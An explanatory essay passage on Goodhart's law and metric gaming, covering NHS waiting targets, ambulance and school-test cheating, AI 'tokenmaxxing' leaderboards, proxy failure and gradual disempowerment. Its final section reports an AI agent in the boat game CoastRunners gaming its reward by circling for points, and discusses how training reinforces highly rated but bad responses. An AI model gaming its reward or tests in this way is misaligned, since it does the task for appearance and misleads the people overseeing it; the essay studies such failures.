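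More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, as is usual when several parties want the same land or electricity. Even then, an agent may gain more by trading with other people than by attacking them, and Gallow notes that their response to an attack could be hard to predict.

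### When encroachment follows

An optimiser takes over its surroundings if it always gains more than it loses by taking another unit of resources, even counting the risk of retaliation, until nothing is left to take. An aim with no stopping rule makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

| Case | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A landowner sells water from a shared source with no cap | Encroachment | The neighbours bear most of the cost |
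| The landowner must pay for the neighbours' losses | A halt while water remains | The price covers the harm |
| A paperclip maximiser lives among equally strong rivals | Mostly trade | Taking steel by force costs more than buying it |
| A paperclip maximiser is far stronger than everyone else | Encroachment | Neither falling returns nor resistance stops it |
| An agent has to deliver one quart of milk quickly | Usually no encroachment | Gathering resources delays the milk |

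The two paperclip maximisers have the same aim, and so do the two landowners. Each pair differs in who bears the harm and who can resist. The milk case is safe mainly because speed matters. An agent with a finite task and plenty of time might still gather resources to make success more certain.

Growing capability tends to weaken both restraints. It makes resources easier to obtain, and it makes resistance less effective unless rivals and regulators improve just as quickly. Good behaviour in a weak optimiser may therefore reflect its circumstances more than its aim, since it may never have had an easy opportunity to take more than its share.

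## What has happened in institutions that were held to a metric?

Most of the famous stories about metrics, such as the doubtful one about the cobras, are about failure. They aren't representative, because people retell disasters and rarely talk about targets that worked. A fairer test needs an institution whose figures somebody checked against other evidence or compared with those of a similar institution that had no target. Both kinds of evidence exist for English hospitals, where staff gamed the targets and some patients came to serious harm, but waits for treatment got shorter.

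### Waiting for an operation in England

In the early 1990s, some patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) waited more than two years for non-emergency hospital treatment. In 2000 the government set English hospitals a maximum wait of 18 months from March 2001, to fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS organisation. Poor ratings put managers' jobs at risk, while good ones gave managers more freedom to run their hospitals. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

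Scotland took charge of its own health policy in 1999 and did not copy the English regime. It kept a maximum wait of 12 months until 2003, but no manager's job depended on meeting it. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Using hospital records from 1997 to 2004, they calculated how much waits changed in each country after the English policy began, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one.

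| Point in the distribution of waits | Estimated effect of the targets |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile (the shortest waits) | 0.9 days longer |
| 25th percentile | 1.1 days longer |
| Median | No clear change |
| 75th percentile | 11 days shorter |
| 90th percentile (the longest waits) | 55 days shorter |
| Mean | 13 days shorter |

Long waits fell a great deal and short ones rose by about a day. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper by the same team, covers people still on the waiting list. The proportion who had waited more than six months fell by about 20%, and the proportion who had waited a year or more fell by close to 60%.

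The gap between the countries arose partly because long waits became more common in Scotland, so the estimates assume that English waits would also have lengthened without targets. That is plausible, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales instead, and Propper and colleagues cite an earlier version of it as also finding that targets shortened waits.

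Non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals didn't shorten waits by turning people away. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays showed no effect. Hospitals under more pressure from the targets were no slower to admit urgent cases, although many doctors had feared that managers would treat routine patients close to the limit ahead of urgent ones.

Death rates within 30 days of admission fell in England relative to Scotland, by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points for heart attacks. The targets deserve little credit for this, since English hospitals under heavy pressure from them had much the same death rates as those under little. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that hospitals shortened waits by giving worse care, at least to the patients they admitted.

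Propper and colleagues suggest that the limits on waiting times worked partly because almost everyone, including NHS staff, already agreed that the waits were too long. The government had also announced the series of limits years ahead, so a hospital gained more from reorganising its work than from a quick fix that would fail the following March. The NHS received more money in the same years. The results hold after a statistical adjustment for spending, but reorganising a hospital is probably easier when funds are growing.

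The improvement varied between hospitals. Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso (2015), in *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care*, find that some hospitals treated all their patients faster, while others shortened long waits by lengthening short ones. This trade-off may explain why the shortest waits rose slightly.

### What the waiting figures hid

Hospitals could also improve their figures without treating anybody, by suspending patients who were not ready for surgery and removing those who no longer needed it. Neither group counted towards the target. Propper and colleagues measured how hospitals reacted when more of their patients were about to exceed the limit. For each extra percentage point of such patients, the average hospital admitted about 40 more people per quarter. It also removed about 14 more from the list and suspended about 8 more, which is roughly one adjustment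 to the list for every two extra admissions.

Some of these adjustments may have been justified, since old lists contain people who have moved or died. Suspensions can't explain the shorter waits in the comparison with Scotland, because the researchers counted every day from the decision to admit a patient until the admission. Removals are harder to judge, because a patient who never reached the hospital doesn't appear in the records of waits or of deaths after treatment. Nobody therefore knows how many of the people removed still needed an operation.

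The limit did not cover planned admissions, such as a course of chemotherapy, but hospitals did not relabel patients to avoid it. Although the share of planned admissions rose by more than nine percentage points relative to Scotland, the rise began before the policy, and hospitals under more pressure did not record more planned cases.

Other hospitals did falsify their lists. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Bevan and Hood stress that nobody audited the figures systematically and that evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance. They concluded in 2006 that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement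 was genuine. The comparison with Scotland has since removed much of that doubt about waiting times, but it provides little evidence about care that nobody measured.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred at a large hospital that had a target for how soon it saw new eye patients, but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher. The hospital's waiting-time figure for new patients may still have been accurate. As the multitask model predicts, the measured appointments took clinic time from the unmeasured ones, which is an example of encroachment inside an institution. National death rates would not have revealed the harm, because this kind of sight loss is not usually fatal.

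The falsified lists are adversarial failures. The eye clinic was also a causal failure. A clinic that sees new patients promptly is usually well run, but this one raised its figure without being run any better. Under the same regime, the goal improved for NHS patients waiting for operations but fell disastrously for these eye patients.

The fifth and last set of star ratings appeared in July 2005, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). The limit on waits remained in place after the ratings ended. It fell to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

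### Ambulances and the eight-minute spike

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the government made this a key target in the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. The target was already six years old, so the new consequences for missing it seem to be the main reason for the jump.

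The size of the real improvement is doubtful. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their response times. If a service records its times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly as the minutes increase. Bevan and Hood show a "corrected" record that instead has a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses of between eight and nine minutes.

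Shaving off less than a minute could explain only part of a rise from 40% to nearly 70%, but services had other ways to improve their figures. They started the clock at different points, and some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening while others classed more than 50%. The rules for sorting calls sometimes gave a patient in urgent need a lower priority than a less serious case. Critics also alleged that some services had moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which would have brought ambulances to more people within eight minutes but made people in rural areas wait longer.

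This was mainly an adversarial failure, and the evidence does not show whether the outcome the target was meant to improve got better or worse. A stricter audit could have caught the spike, which anyone who plots the times can see, but it could not have shown whether moving a depot saved more lives in town than were lost in the countryside.

### Four hours in the emergency department

Another target required English hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer almost every emergency patient within four hours of arrival. The share of patients who stayed longer than that fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

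Patients reported a smaller change. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. People misremember how long they have waited, but only widespread errors would explain a gap of 19 percentage points. The surveys suggest that the gain was real and that hospitals overstated it.

Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals met the target. Doctors reported that managers had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Waiting ambulances couldn't answer other calls, so this took resources from the ambulance service, which had its own target to meet. A related rule required hospitals to give emergency patients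 who needed admission a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Despite this evidence of harm, a later study found that the target probably saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, could not compare hospitals with and without the target, because it covered all of England and nobody had collected systematic data on emergency waits before it began. Instead, they used records from April 2011 to March 2013, in which a very large number of patients left the emergency department right at four hours. They estimated what a smooth distribution of waiting times would have looked like without the target, and treated the difference between that and the actual distribution as the target's effect.

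They found that the target cut waits by 19 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. It also distorted medical decisions, as doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to the wards. The extra admissions involved so little further treatment that many seem to have been a way to end the measured wait. They also helped to raise the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Nevertheless, among the affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% and deaths within a year fell by 3%.

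The target probably helped by speeding up treatment rather than by increasing admissions. The researchers separated the two by comparing groups of patients for whom only one of them varied. The target saved more time for some levels of severity than for others, with little difference in admissions, and it reduced deaths more where it saved more time. When ward crowding varied, the target's effect on admissions changed, but its effects on waits and deaths stayed about the same.

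The estimate depends on staff not having chosen patients with unusually good or bad prospects when they hurried people through. The patients' recorded characteristics show no sign of this, but doctors can see things that records leave out. The study also measures only the short-term effect of the deadline, given the staff and computer systems hospitals had by then.

If the result is right, patients benefited even though doctors gamed the metric. Admitting patients to stop the clock fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but for most patients the easiest way to meet the deadline was to treat them sooner. No scandal ended the target. The government relaxed it from 98% of patients to 95% in November 2010 but kept strong penalties. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency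 visit.

### Test scores in Chicago

In 1996 new leaders took over Chicago's public schools and made standardised tests matter much more, especially for low-achieving pupils. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) investigated how often teachers or administrators responded by cheating, for example by changing pupils' answer sheets. They obtained every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the district's main test from 1993 to 2000.

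Their method combines two signs of cheating. One is a large jump in a class's scores that vanishes the following year, since altering an answer sheet teaches nobody anything. For each class they ranked the average gain against all other classes in the same grade, subject and year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. They then calculated:

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

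| Invented class | This year's rank | Next year's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Very good teacher | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Possible cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.81 |

Pupils of a very good teacher keep much of what they learned, so their scores don't usually fall back the next year. But the scores of a class that had a lucky day would also jump and then fall back, because of the regressional effect, so unusual scores alone prove little.

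The other sign of cheating is a suspicious pattern in the answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. If half of a weak class gives the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are the hardest, luck is an unlikely explanation. Jacob and Levitt also looked for classes whose answers matched too closely overall or matched much more on some questions than on others, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

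In honest classrooms the two signs are almost unrelated, because luck on the day doesn't produce blocks of identical answers. Researchers can therefore estimate how many classes cheated from how often the signs occur together. Suppose 10% of classes show the first sign and 10% show the second. About 1% would show both by chance. If 4% show both, cheating probably accounts for most of the other 3%.

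Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, which summarises the working papers, gives 3 to 5%. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed many moderate cases when the researchers tested it on answer sheets they had altered, and it has little chance of catching a teacher who just allows extra time.

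Chicago's school district then let the researchers test their method directly, a better check than most studies of gaming have. In spring 2002 they picked roughly 120 classrooms to retest under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes where they suspected cheating, while the other classes kept their gains.

Cheating also varied with the incentives. After 1996 it rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones. It was less common in rooms where two grades sat different exams at the same time, which made cheating harder, and in classes with many special-education or bilingual pupils, whose scores the district left out of its official calculations.

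The cheating was an example of both causal and adversarial Goodhart's law. It raised scores in those classrooms without improving learning. Testing did not necessarily fail elsewhere. Jacob and Levitt cite six studies suggesting that holding schools to account for test scores can raise achievement. If about 5% of classes cheated, most of the other 95% may have improved honestly, stayed the same, or used methods the algorithm could not detect.

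Some of those other methods amount to encroachment. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools shifted teaching away from untested areas, and other research showing that they placed more pupils in special education. Neither practice involves false answers, and pupils may really improve in the tested subjects.

Testing remained widespread after the episode. The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, required every state to test elementary pupils each year and to intervene in schools that did not improve enough.

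### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

In 2026 some large technology companies began to judge their employees' use of AI by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Employees soon coined the word "tokenmaxxing" for raising the count on purpose.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in the year it began to track token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* summarises Financial Times interviews with employees. Some automated unnecessary work with MeshClaw, an in-house tool that runs AI agents that can sort email or release software. Amazon's official position was that the figures did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said "Managers are looking at it."

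Meta's employees built their own leaderboard, "Claudeonomics". According to Success magazine, it ranked about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages about 700 million tokens each, far more text than anyone could read in a month. But AI agents can also process huge amounts of text while doing useful work, so it is impossible to tell from the total how much of it was padding.

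A developer meets Amazon's weekly target by using AI once a week, and then has no further reason to use it for show. The leaderboard has no such stopping point, because whenever someone takes the lead, others have to beat a higher total to overtake them.

Finding good uses for AI would lead engineers to use more tokens, but competing on token use does not help them find any. This causal failure became adversarial once employees ran pointless tasks to improve their rank.

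The effect on the goal is much less certain here than in the English or Chicago cases. The evidence comes from a few anonymous employees and some company statements, and nobody has published a comparison of what teams produced with and without a leaderboard. The padding certainly used computing power that somebody had to pay for. AI spending was also a problem at Uber, which had used up its entire annual budget for one AI coding tool by April, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. Mint does not attribute this to a leaderboard, and heavy use of a new tool could have the same effect.

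Both leaderboards were soon taken down. Meta's disappeared after the public learned of it. Amazon shut down KiroRank, which a group of employees had set up informally, over concerns that it encouraged people to inflate their AI use. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A spokesperson said Amazon had never intended the leaderboard to promote use for its own sake.

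By October, Amazon had also revised its guidance for engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the new version encourages them to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) also reports the company's warning that costs can rise when anyone treats token use as a performance target. Amazon still counts tokens to manage its costs, and its teams can still measure their own AI use however they like.

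## What limits an institution's pursuit of a metric, and when do the limits fail?

Organisations treat many of their metrics as targets to reach and then forget about, as with Amazon's weekly target for AI use. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later work, the American political scientist Herbert Simon argued that managers rarely look for the best option, because finding it would take more time and knowledge than they have. Instead, they decide what would be good enough and stop searching once they find it, which Simon called *satisficing*. This is an internal limit on the pursuit of a metric, but the level that counts as good enough can rise. If a call centre easily reaches twelve calls an hour, its manager will probably come to expect thirteen.

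Other departments also limit how far one department can pursue its metric. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things. Sales staff want plenty of stock and accountants want little, and the firm tries to satisfy each group well enough instead of maximising anything. Budgets also run out, and a doctor may refuse to cancel an appointment that a patient needs, even if cancelling it would help meet a target. Limits also come from outside the institution, when customers leave or courts award damages.

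Apart from satisficing and the doctor's conscience, these limits come from outside the person or institution pursuing the metric, and each can weaken. A growing budget lets an institution postpone hard choices, a monopoly's customers cannot switch to a competitor, and a regulator that tracks the same metric as the institution will not notice what the metric does not measure.

### Aims with no natural stopping point

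In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle gave an early account of how a limit disappears. A household needs to acquire only as much property as living well requires, just as a craftsman needs only so many tools, but getting money for its own sake has no limit. Aristotle reasons that people pursue an end without limit, while the end limits the means. A doctor wants as much health as possible for a patient, but only as much medicine as health requires. Once money becomes the end, nothing further determines how much is enough. Aristotle adds that people in this state also turn other skills, including medicine and generalship, into ways of making money.

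The argument explains how the pursuit of a means can lose its limit, but wanting ever more money isn't always a mistake. A charity trying to cure a disease might seek money without limit because its aim is so large that it could put any sum to good use.

Competition can remove a limit even when nobody confuses means with ends, as it did on the token leaderboards. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) claims that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. The proxy is also bound to be imperfect, because it has to be available before the long-term results are known. A journal, for example, has to accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether other researchers can replicate it.

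The economist William Niskanen applied similar reasoning to government departments in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The head of a bureau can't keep its profits, but pay, reputation and power tend to grow with its budget, so Niskanen assumed that bureaus maximise their budgets. The bureau knows what its services cost, the legislature that funds it does not, and the bureau can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose that Q units of a service are worth 20Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 12 each:

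| Units (Q) | Worth to the legislature | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| 6 | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| 8 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 9 | 99 | 108 | −9 |

The legislature would do best with four units, but the budget-maximising bureau offers twice that, eight units for 96. Even this bureau stops there, but only because the legislature would refuse to pay what nine units cost.

Critics have questioned both the bureau's power and its motive. Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, argued that a legislature can ask for a list of prices before it reveals how much it wants. In the example, a legislature that knew each unit cost 12 would buy four. Patrick Dunleavy (1991), in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*, doubted that senior officials want large budgets, because much of the money passes to other people and running a big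 routine programme is dull. He argued that many officials would prefer a small office close to ministers. Niskanen later accepted that bureaus care less about the size of their total budget than about having spare money they can spend as they like. His model is best read as a description of what happens when growth rewards officials and nobody else can see their costs.

### People who adopt the metric as their own aim

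Professional norms restrain an institution only while its staff care about something other than the metric. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose that concern. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to reason mainly from the simplified version. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the step count.

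An employee who pursues a metric only for a bonus will probably stop when the bonus ends, but one who has undergone value capture has no reason to. Nguyen objects that institutions design metrics to be easy to compare across many people, so a metric is unlikely to suit any one person's life. Manheim describes a similar problem in managers, "strategy surrogation", in which they forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal. He blames this largely on vague goals.

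In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases, but points out that a distorted value can still be useful when the true one is too complicated to measure. In his example, the true value of a life is its happiness (x) plus its beauty (y), and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss for a person who started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a small gain for one who started with 2 of each (a total of 4). Both could have reached about 6.6 by pursuing the two values equally. On this model, value capture does most harm to people who were already balancing their values well.

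### How competition pushes a proxy away from its goal

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single mechanism for failures in schools, firms, brains and animals. A *regulator* has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select *agents*. In Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal), so it rewarded residents (the agents) for the number of rat tails they handed in (the proxy). People cut off tails and released the rats, and some bred rats for their tails.

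Regulators rely on proxies for three reasons. They often can't observe the goal directly (nobody could continuously count rats, for example). They can't foresee every consequence of what agents do. They also have to choose between agents, and consistent choices require ranking them on a single scale.

The pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be many ways to affect the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Agents then have three kinds of action available:

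- Some actions serve only the goal, such as clearing away the rubbish that rats eat.
- Others serve both goal and proxy, such as killing a rat and handing in its tail.
- Others serve only the proxy, such as cutting off the tail and letting the rat go.

A regulator pays for the proxy to encourage actions that serve both the proxy and the goal. But the payment also leads people to put effort into actions that serve only the proxy, which are often easier, and it can draw effort away from actions that serve only the goal. Rat farming was worse, because it produced more rats. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more of these easy ways to raise the proxy, though they say nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

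No agent has to intend any of this, as the biological cases show. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, apparently because the red pigments indicate health. Some male fish have evolved substitute pigments that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment. Newborn opossums race to their mother's pouch, where one observer counted 18 of them competing for 13 teats. Winning the race is a proxy for health, but a weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one. Infants with strong forearms survive more often and pass on the trait. Selection can therefore produce much the same result as the scheming in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant.

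Regulators may respond by demanding more of the proxy or adding new requirements, and agents then adapt again. John and colleagues call this cycle the *proxy treadmill*. In early pregnancy, for example, a mother's body uses a hormone as a sign that the embryo is viable. Primate embryos evolved their own version of the hormone, mothers came to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. Universities similarly look for other evidence once school grades have inflated.

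It is hard for one institution to stop pursuing a metric while its competitors continue. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the attempt.

### What holds proxy failure in check

Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it fail. Some biological signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate. Others may stay reliable because only healthy animals can sustain them, although biologists dispute how common this is. According to John and colleagues, the main restraint is selection on the regulator itself. A peahen that chooses a mate by misleading signals may have weaker young, and a firm whose targets mislead its managers may go bankrupt.

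Selection pressure on the top level of an institution can limit proxy failure at lower levels, through what has been called a *proxy cascade*. Suppose a firm judges its sales department on revenue, and the department judges its staff on the number of calls they make. If the staff make short calls that sell nothing, revenue falls and the head of the department has a reason to change the rule. By the same reasoning, a proxy can fail badly and for a long time in an institution that no outside force can punish.

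However, the cascade protects only what its highest measure covers. In an interview published by the University of Bonn, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza, who co-wrote the paper, says that profit is itself only a proxy for welfare and leaves out ecological damage, which is why he suggests carbon taxes. A firm can also make more money by selling food that people find hard to stop eating. At Wells Fargo, pressure to sell more products led branch staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank remained profitable and dropped the sales goals only after regulators fined it in 2016.

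The people expected to object to an inflated number may also benefit from it. Milind Watve, in a commentary published with the paper, calls this *proxy complementarity*. When a journal's impact factor rises, the journal and its authors both gain, and the agency that funded the research may gain too.

Other commentators questioned the theory itself. Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal may be to have attractive sons, in which case a huge tail is a success. Pernu made a similar point about addiction, which is a failure for the person but not for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that proxy failure always depends on whose goal is considered. That is reasonable, but almost any outcome is a failure for some goal, so a prediction of failure is testable only if the researcher states the goal in advance.

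Fernández-Dols argued that the problem is often the goal itself, because nobody can translate justice or sanctity into a definite standard, and institutions can last for centuries on the illusion that they are achieving such aims. John and colleagues accept that proxies often serve to justify those in power, but answer that people can still approximate a worthy goal. The objection is stronger against their account of what restrains institutions, because selection won't remove an institution's bad proxies if the institution can survive without achieving its goal.

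Watve and Kapeller's team pointed out that a proxy can be poor from the start. John and colleagues now call this *open* failure, and reserve *closed* failure for a proxy that gets worse because people optimise it. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but usually makes a closed one worse.

### Is a corporation a runaway optimiser?

In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as slow artificial intelligences that people built centuries before computers. He suggested that they pursue profit much as the imaginary paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. The same month, another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technology executives who fear such a machine are describing their own companies. He argued that the machine and the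 companies both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their aim is a good one.

The comparison is partly right. No amount of profit counts as enough, and investors may replace a chief executive who decides otherwise. Like the landowner with his pumps, a company can leave other people to bear the harm it causes. It can also weaken the external limits on it by lobbying legislators or buying its rivals.

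A corporation is much less unified than an optimiser. John and colleagues mention a large bank that rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches, which a true profit-maximiser would not have done. A corporation is also not much cleverer than its cleverest employees at problems it can't divide up. In *Corporations vs. Superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that companies exceed individuals mainly at work that many people can do in parallel. Choosing a chess move can't be divided up in this way, and in 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

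The blogger Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), argues that even if corporations are harmful, the fear of AI could still be justified. Chiang is also too quick to deny that companies have insight, since their employees have it and sometimes act on it, as when an Amazon executive told staff to stop using AI for its own sake. Corporations show that encroachment doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but they are a poor guide to how far it could go, because they can act only through people who may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

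### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, competition will favour institutions that replace people, and those institutions will have less reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. People's losses of influence can also reinforce each other, as when companies that employ few people use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. The paper compares a state that relies on AI instead of people to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less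 on its citizens.

Owning companies and electing governments might not be enough to protect people if machines did their work. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, but it was a stable one before it found the oil. Pensioners keep their rights and incomes after they stop working, but they live among workers who expect to become pensioners. Votes and property also depend on officials, judges and police who respect them. If machines did those jobs too, people who lost their rights could no longer strike or refuse orders to get them back.

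AI systems that did what their users wanted could make people more powerful, for example by helping them scrutinise officials, but they wouldn't remove competition between companies. A company that told its AI to protect jobs could still lose business to one that didn't, unless the law required both to protect jobs.

The claim that institutions behave better when they need people is plausible, and the oil states give it some support. The prediction of a general loss of control is much less certain. It would come true only if AI replaced nearly all kinds of work, including governing, and people failed to use their votes and property to protect themselves while they still could.

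### Better metrics and what they cost

Institutions can also change the metric. Manheim reviews several ways to make one harder to exploit, each of which gives up something else.

*Secrecy* prevents people from aiming at the metric. If candidates for a permanent university post don't know which measures the committee will use, they have more reason to do good work in general. This works only if they understand the goal without the metric. Secrecy also wears off, because people can infer the metric from who gets rewarded, and managers who are judged on the results have a reason to leak it. Secrecy therefore suits a measure that changes after each use, like the questions in an exam. It also makes the process look unfair, and in some settings the law requires openness.

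An institution that uses *randomisation* tells people the possible measures but not which one will count. In the hundred-hours example, a team divides its week between answering calls, which the firm measures, and fixing faults, which it doesn't. Suppose the firm rewards fault-fixing instead of calls in one week out of five, chosen at random, and reveals which measure counted only when the week is over. A team that maximises its average reward will spend about 94 hours on calls and 6 on faults. If the firm makes the reward for faults four times as large, the team will split its time evenly, which is the best division. The firm has to measure faults in only a fifth of the weeks, but the team's pay now depends heavily on luck. Manheim warns that people may find this unfair or too confusing to motivate them.

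*Diversification* adds measures. The firm could reward both kinds of work every week and get the same even split without a lottery, but it would have to measure both all the time. Manheim points out that even a rough measure of something neglected can be useful, because leaving it out gives it a weight of zero. But each new measure needs its own defence against gaming, and several measures with the same weakness add little protection. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat in all of them, and the extra tests take up teaching time. In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza recalls that his father, who worked in a hospital, saw the number of administrators grow relative to medical staff.

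Institutions can also choose the weights after the work is done, when it is too late to game them, but this delays feedback and lets whoever chooses them favour some people over others. Reviews by colleagues can catch sloppy work that a count would miss, but they take time and reward flattery.

The remedy closest to Simon's satisficing is to reward people for reaching a set level but not for exceeding it. Salespeople who have met their quota then have less reason to pester customers or steal credit from each other. But a limit can become a target. Manheim cites a cap on airline crews' working hours, after which airlines scheduled crews as close to the cap as they could. Some crews may have worked longer than they did before the cap.

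## What happens when AI systems are trained and ranked on imperfect scores?

People who work towards a bonus usually cared about other things before anyone offered it, and those concerns limit what some of them will do to get it. By contrast, developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour through scores, so a fault in a score can become a fault in the system. Scores also influence which systems developers release and which ones customers buy.

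### How a score shapes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually refine it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Because the update depends only on the rating, training strengthens whatever produced a highly rated response, even if the response earned its rating for a bad reason.

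A program can rate code by running a set of tests and counting the passes. People can't read every response a model writes in training, so for ordinary conversation developers use a reward model to predict how people would judge each response. OpenAI combines many such signals, and the weight it gives each one affects how the model behaves.

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, usually affects models less directly than a training score does. Developers test several versions and keep the one that scores best, which selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose ten versions of a model would each solve 80% of problems in the long run. On a benchmark of 500 problems, chance typically moves a score by about 1.8 percentage points. If each version's luck were independent, the best score of the ten would average nearly 83%, even though the version that earned it was no better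 than the others.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) claims that benchmarks feed directly into the reward a model optimises, with no person in between. This happens when a developer trains the model on the benchmark or on very similar problems. If developers keep a benchmark out of training, it can influence the model only through their decisions, so they have a chance to notice that something is wrong.

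### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed these points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

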